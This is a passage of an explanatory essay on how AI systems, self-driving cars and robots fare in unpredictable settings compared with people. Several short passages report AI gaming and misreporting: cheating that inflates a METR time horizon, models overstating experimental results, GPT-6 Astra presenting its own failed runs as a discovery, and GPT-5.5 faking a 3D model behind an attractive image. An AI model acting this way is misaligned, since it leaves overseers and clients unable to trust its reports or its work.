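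Preparing a system for particular games may not help it with others. One set of tools that researchers built around Claude Opus 4.6 raised its score on one public game from 0 to 97.1 per cent but left it at 0 on another. Astra, by contrast, did well across the hidden games. If practice on many games taught it to learn new ones, that is a fairly general skill. People also bring past experience to the test. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) uses recordings of people thinking aloud as they played to describe how they drew on prior knowledge.

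The gap, as ARC-AGI-3 measures it, therefore closed in about six months. Not all language models have this ability yet, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored only 0.42 per cent in October. Astra's run was expensive, at about $340 a game, compared with about $13 for each game a human tester attempted.

ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI and points out that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals. Nothing in them changes until the player acts, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The games are unfamiliar but very stable. The test is therefore good evidence against the claim that AI needs people to tell it the rules in advance, but it provides no evidence about settings whose rules keep changing.

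### Messier tasks

The foundation's paper also argues that reasoning models can automate work wherever they have enough knowledge of the field and an exact check on their answers, but many jobs have no such check. METR, an organisation that tests AI models' abilities, studied the effect of this and other complications in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR then scored many of its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Among tasks that took people equally long, models did worse on the messier ones. They had particular trouble when they got no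 clear feedback or had to seek out information themselves.

But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, and METR found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. For example, if models could manage one-hour tidy tasks and 15-minute messy tasks, and both lengths doubled every seven months, performance on messy tasks would always be 14 months behind. Models would still eventually manage messy tasks of any given length.

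Even METR's messier tasks were tidier than most real work, because nearly all had automatic scoring and few involved dealing with other agents. METR therefore also tested models on a handful of real jobs from its own software projects. One job was to write simple comments in ten files. The project's maintainers took less than five minutes to do it, but the models failed in all 30 attempts.

Outside programmers also found these jobs hard, generally taking 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One needed 93 minutes for the same comments. The models did about as well as their time horizons predicted when METR measured the jobs by the outsiders' times. Much of the difficulty therefore came from lack of exposure to the project.

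Time horizons have since become harder to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

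Cheating also complicates the results. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if attempts involving cheating counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

Results from real work in 2026 still suggest that the gap is closing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did much better at some kinds of work than others, completing 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run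 finished models.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities.

### Inventing a training method

People who do messy work can often learn from similar cases, but an inventor has no example of the answer. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could work without one, by having them look for a way of training AI models that would match a recent human invention they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

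GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models also overstated their results in their reports. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an earlier study with a similar outcome. Agents did all the engineering for two research questions whose answers were still unpublished, but the people who had originally worked on the questions rejected both resulting papers.

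These results are poor, and lack of exposure doesn't excuse them, because the task was to invent something. But they don't show that the weakness is permanent. Epoch compared the agents with a single human method, which it could choose only because the method had worked. Many researchers' ideas fail, so a fairer comparison would give a group of researchers the same problem and budget. AI has also produced new proofs of famous conjectures this year, so it can evidently find some things that nobody has shown it. Better training methods may be harder for it to find because testing each idea requires a slow and expensive experiment, while a mathematician or a computer can check a proof step by step.

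The test is also difficult to repeat. Two newer models did better but still did not fully match the human method. Their training data already included information about that method, so their improvement may owe more to recall than to invention. To find out whether the gap is closing, Epoch will need a new method for each generation of models, and will have to run the test before information about the method enters their training data.

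## How driverless cars, robots and software agents fare outside prepared settings

On public roads, unlike in controlled tests, researchers don't decide what changes. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that it operated in 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026. Waymo's record is probably the best available evidence of how an AI system copes with conditions its makers don't control.

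Waymo's cars are Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, meaning they do all the driving with nobody supervising, but only under certain conditions. Level 5, a car that can drive itself under all conditions, does not exist yet. Waymo therefore still chooses which streets and weather its cars drive in. In Floridi's terms this is a kind of envelope, though it consists mostly of maps, service limits and remote staff, and the streets are ordinary.

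### Waymo's crash record

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. The cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel between 2021 and 2024, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than people driving in the same places and years, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, or about 1.3 per million miles, which puts the human rate at about four per million miles.

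Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage as a crash, whereas many drivers keep quiet about a dent to avoid a higher insurance premium. To arrive at the figure of 64, the researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving Waymo and other companies, and kept the 22 per cent that they judged a reasonable person would have reported. They counted a crash that set off an airbag, for example, but not one where somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. If these judgements distort the comparison, they may well do so in favour of human drivers, because around half of human drivers' crashes never reach the police.

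Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher. Because the results varied so much between cities, the four-city average is a poor guide to how Waymo would compare with human drivers in another city.

The advantage also varied between kinds of crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the source of these figures, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human-driven cars did, and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often. Software never gets drunk, sleepy or distracted by a phone, which probably explains much of the advantage. That makes ordinary driving safer but helps little in situations the software handles wrongly.

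The study ends in 2024, so it excludes the freeway rides Waymo began offering the public a year later. It can't establish much about deaths, because even human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one in 50 million miles, given the American rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million. It also doesn't count a car that blocks a junction for half an hour without touching anything. And when Waymo keeps its fleet off the road during a storm, it adds no miles to its record, while the human record includes the miles that many people drive in that storm.

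A good average can also hide very bad performance in rare conditions. Suppose 99.9 per cent of a car's miles are ordinary, and on these it crashes 0.32 times as often as a person. On the remaining 0.1 per cent it crashes r times as often as a person. For simplicity, let people crash equally often in both. The car's overall record is as bad as a person's only if

0.999 × 0.32 + 0.001 × r = 1,

which gives an r of about 680. The car could be hundreds of times worse than a person in the strangest thousandth of its driving and still be safer overall. Nothing suggests that Waymo's cars are anywhere near that bad, but the crash rate alone could not rule it out.

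More recent figures also look good. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, and the company now puts the reduction in injury crashes at 82 per cent.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and then take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, however, the software first requests confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go, and the car waits for an answer.

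Waymo (2026) gave California's public utilities regulator a fuller account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Then, at about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and the answers came more slowly. Cars waiting at dark junctions added to the traffic jams. An hour later Waymo suspended the service. Its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96 per cent of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and after the rest somebody had to fetch it. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* describes cars that halted in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to steer around them. The mayor asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the streets.

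An example with invented numbers shows why a fallback that works every day can fail like this. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1 per cent chance of needing help in any given minute, and 20 helpers can each answer one request a minute. On average, eight requests arrive each minute. If the cars run into trouble independently, more than 20 will arrive in the same minute only about once a week, so the company seems to have plenty of staff.

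A blackout now quadruples each car's chance of needing help, to 4 per cent. The cars send 32 requests in the first minute, and the helpers answer 20. Even though a waiting car sends no further requests, about 100 cars are waiting after ten minutes. The queue levels off at about 300 cars, more than a third of the fleet, with each car stopped for a quarter of an hour. On real streets the delays would be worse, because stationary cars block junctions and hold up the cars behind them. Insurers face the same problem with earthquakes, which are harder to insure against than burglaries because all the claims come in together.

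Testing the cars one at a time would not have revealed this weakness, since each request was reasonable. Waymo had introduced the confirmations when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. After this outage, it added an alarm for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a whole district as blacked out, so that cars there need to ask less often. These changes should help in the next power failure, but people had to recognise this kind of event and build it into the system. By Kriuk's definition, a system that needs such outside changes is narrow.

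### Driving into water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but only slowed the car down and kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The flood swept the car into a creek.

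After recalling 3,791 vehicles, Waymo first changed their maps and added weather rules to keep them off fast roads when flooding was likely. This did not make the cars any better at dealing with water, and engineers continued to work on a permanent solution. A month later, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. Waymo had to recover one car there and "a handful" of others were held up, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). One of the newspaper's reporters was in a car that drove through flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo paused its service in Atlanta for a week, and for a time in Nashville and four Texas cities.

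Heavy rain gave downtown San Francisco its wettest 18 November since 1918. Waymo had reduced the number of cars on the road beforehand because of the forecast, but at least five still got stuck in flooded streets before the company suspended service at about 11 a.m. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that remote staff needed half an hour to move one car, with a passenger inside, into the right-hand lane. The following Monday, Waymo suspended service at 4 a.m., ahead of the next storm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*.

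The cars' behaviour may have improved between April and November. In San Antonio the car drove on into the flood, while Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars that seemed unable or unwilling to go through the water and blocked the road. That is a nuisance, but much safer than being carried down a creek. Both times, however, Waymo relied on keeping its cars away from the water.

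### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Freeways are simpler than city streets in many ways, since they have no pedestrians, crossings or oncoming traffic. Roadworks are the exception because workers change the layout overnight and mark the new one with cones and temporary signs. The table combines Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), with CBS News' later report, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. DMV stands for Department of Motor Vehicles.

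| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks six times | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures |
| 18 May | In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo stopped freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and changed their software |
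| 25 June | Waymo began to resume freeway driving | |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco | The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November |
| 6 November | A car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing all the traffic | The DMV cited this incident too |

Waymo found two causes for the incidents in May. Sometimes the software did not recognise the construction zone, and sometimes it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. For instance, a program that puts too much weight on avoiding a merging lorry may rate a gap between two cones as safer. The new software was supposed to correct both faults and to slow the car down whenever it might be among roadworks.

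Nobody was hurt in the November construction-zone incidents, but such incidents can be frightening. Elliot Slade, who was riding with his fiancée in May, told CBS News that their car sped up as it passed construction signs, with police behind it, and that he thought they were going to die. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents came after the company's corrections. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in its other markets but kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel. It still provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

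### A lasting limit or slow learning

Waymo corrected the same fault twice, and it came back both times. Citing the floods, Engadget suggests that the problem may be more complicated than it appears.

Thirteen incursions led to the recall, and the DMV cited three cars in November. The lower number could mean that the new software works better, or that Waymo's cars drove fewer freeway miles in between. A fair comparison needs the number of roadworks the cars encountered in each period, including those they handled correctly.

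How far each correction carries over to other situations matters even more. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare problem on the roads, and a car meets each kind once every 100 million miles on average. It will then meet some kind of rare problem every 100,000 miles on average. If engineers correct ten kinds a year, they will have dealt with only 5 per cent of them after five years. If each correction also fixes 19 related kinds, they will have dealt with all 1,000 in that time.

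So far, the corrections do not seem to carry over well to other situations. Better information about planned closures in Phoenix did not stop cars in California from driving between cones. The flood remedy restricted where cars could go, so it could not improve how they handled water. Ordinary driving skills, however, have carried over well enough for Waymo to open in one city after another.

Waymo's preparation for snow is an example of the slower, more thorough approach. *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company's cars drove tens of thousands of miles in places such as Upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Engineers also made cars lose their grip on ice at closed tracks and simulated rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans. The software learned to tell snow, slush and ice apart and to drive more gently when the tyres start to slip. Waymo was still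 testing its cars in snow more than a year later, although it had already opened a service in Denver.

This method should work for snow because there is plenty to practise in. Rare events provide much less to learn from, as with the weather models trained without strong cyclones. Simulation can make up for this only if the simulated event, such as a flood, behaves like a real one. Floridi makes the same point about simulated football.

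Slow learning is the better explanation at present. The known failures have had fairly mundane causes, such as a queue of unanswered requests or a wrong ranking of hazards, and both look like things a program could get right. The record also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that self-driving cars need to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Waymo's cars are far less reliable than that, yet they crash much less than people do. They have also done well by Rapaport's standard, the total number of serious accidents. But critics are right that the fleet does not adapt to a new kind of emergency by itself. Engineers have usually learned of the problem from an incident and then changed the software, the maps or the rules.

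### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A household robot has to handle objects all day, whereas a driverless car succeeds mostly by not touching anything. The robot also has to cope with differences between homes, such as which kitchen drawer holds the spoons.

In April 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence tested π0.5, a model that controlled two-armed robots on wheels, in homes that were not in its training data. The robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms, putting dishes in the sink and clothes in the laundry basket. The company had trained the model on about 400 hours of such work recorded in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other kinds of robot and from the Internet. As the number of training homes approached 100, the model did nearly as well in an unfamiliar home as a version trained in that home. It still made many mistakes, and its scores gave credit for partly finished chores.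 But varied training had removed most of the disadvantage of working in a new place, as defenders of general learning would expect.

Later that year a successor folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. It did not need clothes fed into a box one at a time, as FoldiMate would have. During the robot's training, human operators had taken over when it went wrong, and the model learned from their corrections as well as from its own attempts. This training roughly halved its failure rate.

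Reliability is the harder part, because chores have many steps. If a robot gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will complete a 20-step chore about 67 per cent of the time. At 99.8 per cent per step, that rises to 96 per cent. A robot that fails often enough to need constant watching saves its owner little or no time.

In 2026 general-purpose models began to control robots. Anthropic says its model Claude Fable 5.2 can do so even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes the announcement, which mentions physical robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, the model did better than most AI systems built specifically for robots. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that it scored 64.9 per cent in Anthropic's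 own tests, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 per cent. Because the test was simulated, the result is weak evidence of how well the model would do housework. But it bears on the claim by Roli and colleagues that a robot could complete an unfamiliar task only by luck, since the model used knowledge it had gained elsewhere.

### Agents that run a business

Software agents don't handle physical objects, but the people they deal with can be unpredictable. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the model only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold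 metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and let customers talk it into discounts. For a while it also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

Newer models did better in a second trial and mostly stopped losing money, but the staff could still talk them into bad deals. Anthropic's employees enjoyed looking for the shopkeeper's weaknesses, much as mediocre Go players learned to trick the program KataGo. Even when a business has steady demand, its customers can change their behaviour as soon as they find out what works.

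In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, gave Fable 5.2 a more open task. He told it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month, according to his account in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for people who sell equipment to local governments. It would tell them, before the official call for bids, which parks and water systems were about to get money. The model read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties, wrote the first issues, and drew up prices and a marketing plan. This is far beyond what the shopkeeper of 2025 could do, but only a period of trading can show whether anybody will pay for the newsletter.

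He also asked the model to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. As far as he knows, nobody had published instructions for this. The model studied the keyboard's existing software to learn how the lights and the knob work, then wrote six games that were playable on the first try. This suggests that the model can handle an unfamiliar device if it can learn how the device works by reading.

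### Paid freelance projects

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on a wider range of work, using 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and paid $200. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different shape. Others wanted a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company, or a clean floor plan drawn from a scan and some photographs. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and pass it if they think a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

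| Agent or model | Projects passed |
|---|---|
| Manus, the best at the launch | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last three figures are from Anthropic's comparison of November 2026, which Hinchcliffe reports. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. Some of the rise up to Fable 5 came from more generous test conditions. The early agents could spend $30 on a project, according to Scale AI, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and take up to 24 hours, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 also had a second agent to inspect the work as a demanding client would and send it back for revision. This is a fair test of what agents can do, since a client cares only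 about the result, but the rise in scores overstates how much the models themselves improved.

Fable 5.2 still fails most of the freelance projects. An agent's chance of success on them doesn't fall as the human working time rises, unlike in programming, where METR found that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or try out a video game as it runs.

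The index leaves out physical work, projects whose results take a long time to judge, and jobs that require the freelancer to deal directly with the client. The agent gets a complete brief and all the files, and nothing changes while it works. The projects are varied and often unfamiliar, but they are as stable as the games in ARC-AGI-3. The index does not test how an agent copes with a client who changes her mind halfway through.

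Training agents for such work is hard because the work is difficult to check automatically. The Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to act as a judge, which opened both pieces of work and decided whether a client would accept the machine's version. After calibration on older models, it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the three-dimensional model that the picture was supposed to be based on was a crude, misshapen block. Catching this requires opening the model in the right program and looking at it. A developer who used such a judge to reward an agent in training would teach the agent to fake work in this way.

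Epoch AI's tests on its own office work lead to a similar conclusion. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best models met 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. Given many samples of Epoch's charts, Fable 5.1 produced one so crowded that it was hard to read. However, the researchers had already dropped a simpler chart-making task from the test because the model could usually do it in one try and Epoch now partly automates that step.

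GPT-6 Astra made one of the mistakes while running a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models, which would have misled any reader who trusted its report. Astra did not detect that something was wrong and send for help, as Waymo's cars at least did when they waited at dark traffic lights in the blackout.

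## Whether people depend on predictable environments as much as AI does

AI's failures in unpredictable environments count against general AI only if people would do much better in them. People are the usual example of general intelligence, so if their abilities also depend on predictable environments, that dependence cannot rule out general intelligence in a machine. Gigerenzer assumes in his stable-world principle that people depend on such environments less than complex algorithms do.

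### When expert intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman documented errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others who decide well under pressure. When they explored their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed. They hold that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues about what will happen and the expert has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

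Klein's fire commanders usually met both conditions. They had seen so many fires that a single plan tended to come to mind. They imagined carrying it out and adjusted it if it seemed likely to fail. Nurses in newborn intensive care could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't explain how. A few of the signs they relied on were the opposite of those in adults.

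Experience is a poor guide when either condition is missing. Stock traders get plenty of practice, but a share's price already reflects any public clue to its future. In a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than ordinary newspaper readers did. Firefighters lack the second condition in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has unexpected damage. There may well be signs of an imminent collapse, but the firefighters have never had the chance to learn them.

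Experts often don't notice that a condition is missing. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt just as sure that he understood each candidate.

Statistical formulas frequently beat professionals when the cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which the formula did better in 63, the professionals in 8, and the rest showed no difference. Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. One researcher fitted a formula to the past diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians, and on new patients the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because the clinician's judgements were inconsistent.

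So an unpredictable setting hurts people too, sometimes more than it hurts a simple algorithm. But Kahneman and Klein's two conditions apply only to intuition, and people can also stop and reason, or ask somebody who knows more.

### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called an environment "kind" if experience there teaches the right lessons and "wicked" if it teaches the wrong ones. His example of a wicked environment was the practice of a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for recognising typhoid before any symptoms were obvious. The doctor felt each patient's tongue before predicting typhoid, and he was always right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was giving them the disease.

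Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, distinguish kind from wicked environments more exactly by comparing the setting where someone learns with the setting where they apply the lesson. An environment is kind if the two match apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically, in which case more experience may not help.

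Suppose a manager hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test, and 80 per cent of them turn out well. She concludes that the test works, but she never sees how the rejected applicants would have done, and perhaps 80 per cent of them would have turned out well too. Nobody tells her when the local university later lowers its standards and the best candidates stop applying.

The change in applicants is a distribution shift, and it misleads the manager for the same reason it would mislead a program trained on her records. Hogarth and colleagues observe that people often assume that the setting where they learned something matches the one where they apply it. They add that a changing environment can still be kind if the learner can work out how it changes, as people do with the seasons. Defenders of general learning make a similar argument about machines.

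### Why learning evolved

In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens argued that whether an animal benefits from being able to learn depends on how its environment changes between generations and within its lifetime.

Suppose one of two kinds of berry makes an animal ill, and which kind it is can change. An animal with an inborn preference chooses correctly a share p of the time. A learner tries both kinds when young, and what it discovers is still true at a later meal with probability q. If learning has a cost c, measured on the same scale, it pays when

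q − c > p.

Learning helps only when the environment changes enough to make fixed behaviour fail but stays regular enough for experience to remain useful. Suppose one of two kinds of food is poisonous, and let p be the chance that fixed behaviour picks the safe kind and q the chance that a learner does. If the poisonous kind never changes, p can reach 1 and learning has no benefit. If it changes at random before every meal, p and q are both 0.5, and learning again has no benefit. But if it changes between generations and hardly ever within one, p is 0.5 and q might be 0.95. If learning itself takes 0.05 off the score, the learner still scores 0.90, compared with 0.50 for fixed behaviour.

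In 2009 Aimee Dunlap and Stephens tested this idea by breeding fruit flies for 30 generations under different patterns of change. Some patterns favoured flies that learned and others selected against them, as the theory predicts.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith developed a broader version of the idea, in which the function of thought is to help an organism deal with a complex environment. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) draws on his work to argue that general intelligence is wasteful in a stable and predictable setting. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest, while horseshoe crabs have survived for more than 450 million years without such a brain. But Klotz also cites evidence that birds with relatively large brains have lower death rates, perhaps because they cope better with new problems.

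This reverses part of the critics' argument, because a moderate amount of unpredictability makes general intelligence worth having. If the world were as stable as the rules of chess, an animal could inherit all the behavior it needed and would have little use for general intelligence. The biology shows that human intelligence also depends on regularities in the environment, though it doesn't show that machines can find the regularities that animals find.

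### Surroundings that people build for themselves

People also make their surroundings more regular for themselves, and they did so long before they built what Floridi calls envelopes for machines such as dishwashers. A visitor can drive across an unfamiliar city because somebody painted lanes, put up signs and numbered the houses. Courts and contracts make it likely that a supplier will deliver what he promised to a stranger. Written notes let a nurse on the night shift learn what happened during the day.

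*Limits to Learning*, an essay on a web forum, uses Arctic exploration to show what can happen when this support is missing. Many European explorers starved or died in places where Inuit families lived, because they didn't know how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make suitable clothes. The essay also answers Yudkowsky's example of the astronauts on the Moon. They had practised exhaustively in simulators and experimental vehicles, so the Moon was not far outside their training.

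The essay concludes that people cannot stray far from what their culture has taught them. That is true of most people most of the time, but the ancestors of the Inuit had to work out how to live in the Arctic without instructions, even if it took them many generations. Humanity as a whole is far more adaptable than an individual who has to survive a single winter. A critic could fairly point out that people built their own predictable environments, while machines mostly depend on people to build theirs. But each individual also depends on things other people built, as drivers depend on roads.

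### Predicting the course of a life

Some outcomes are hard to predict even with excellent data. Matthew Salganik and colleagues showed this in 2020 with a contest based on a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth. They gave researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected until the child was about nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. These included the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted.

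The organisers had kept back some families' outcomes, and they scored the predictions by

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true outcome, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average outcome in the training data. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the average for everybody scores 0. Of 160 teams, many using complex machine learning, the best scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well.

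Gigerenzer cites this result as support for his principle, and it does show that complexity improved the predictions very little, though the simple model also did badly. The contest didn't test whether people predict lives better than machines, because it did not ask social workers or teachers to make predictions from the same files.

In a 2024 study, Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families at length to find out why the models made errors. Some of what mattered happened after the last survey, so no model could have used it. For instance, a parent's death when a child is 12 may ruin her grades, but it can't appear in a file that ends when she is 9. The surveys had missed other things or measured them crudely. Models also make mistakes because they have too few families to learn from. Data from more families would reduce those mistakes, but it wouldn't add the parent's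 death to the child's file, and a person reading that file wouldn't know about the death either.

### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests compare people and AI more directly, since both must answer before anyone knows the outcome. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

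Superforecasters, the top performers in forecasting tournaments, do much better than Tetlock's earlier research on experts might suggest, at least over shorter periods. In a 2015 study, they could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

Superforecasters still had a clear lead over language models in October 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports results from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters in which lower scores are better. After adjusting for question difficulty, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101. The public's median forecast had already fallen behind the best models, ranking 22nd, down from second a year earlier.

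Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. A few months earlier, superforecasters had led the nearest AI on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. On this scale, according to Epoch AI, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

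Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its objections are reasonable. Its *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems answer new questions and keep improving. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, also from Good Judgment, adds that with so many systems in the test, one will eventually come out ahead by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a lucky win, at least one would win 64 per cent of the time.

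Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids both problems by comparing a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten bots on the same live questions, and by choosing the bots based on their results on other questions. The table gives the bot team's average score per question. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Clear lead for the professionals? |
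|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

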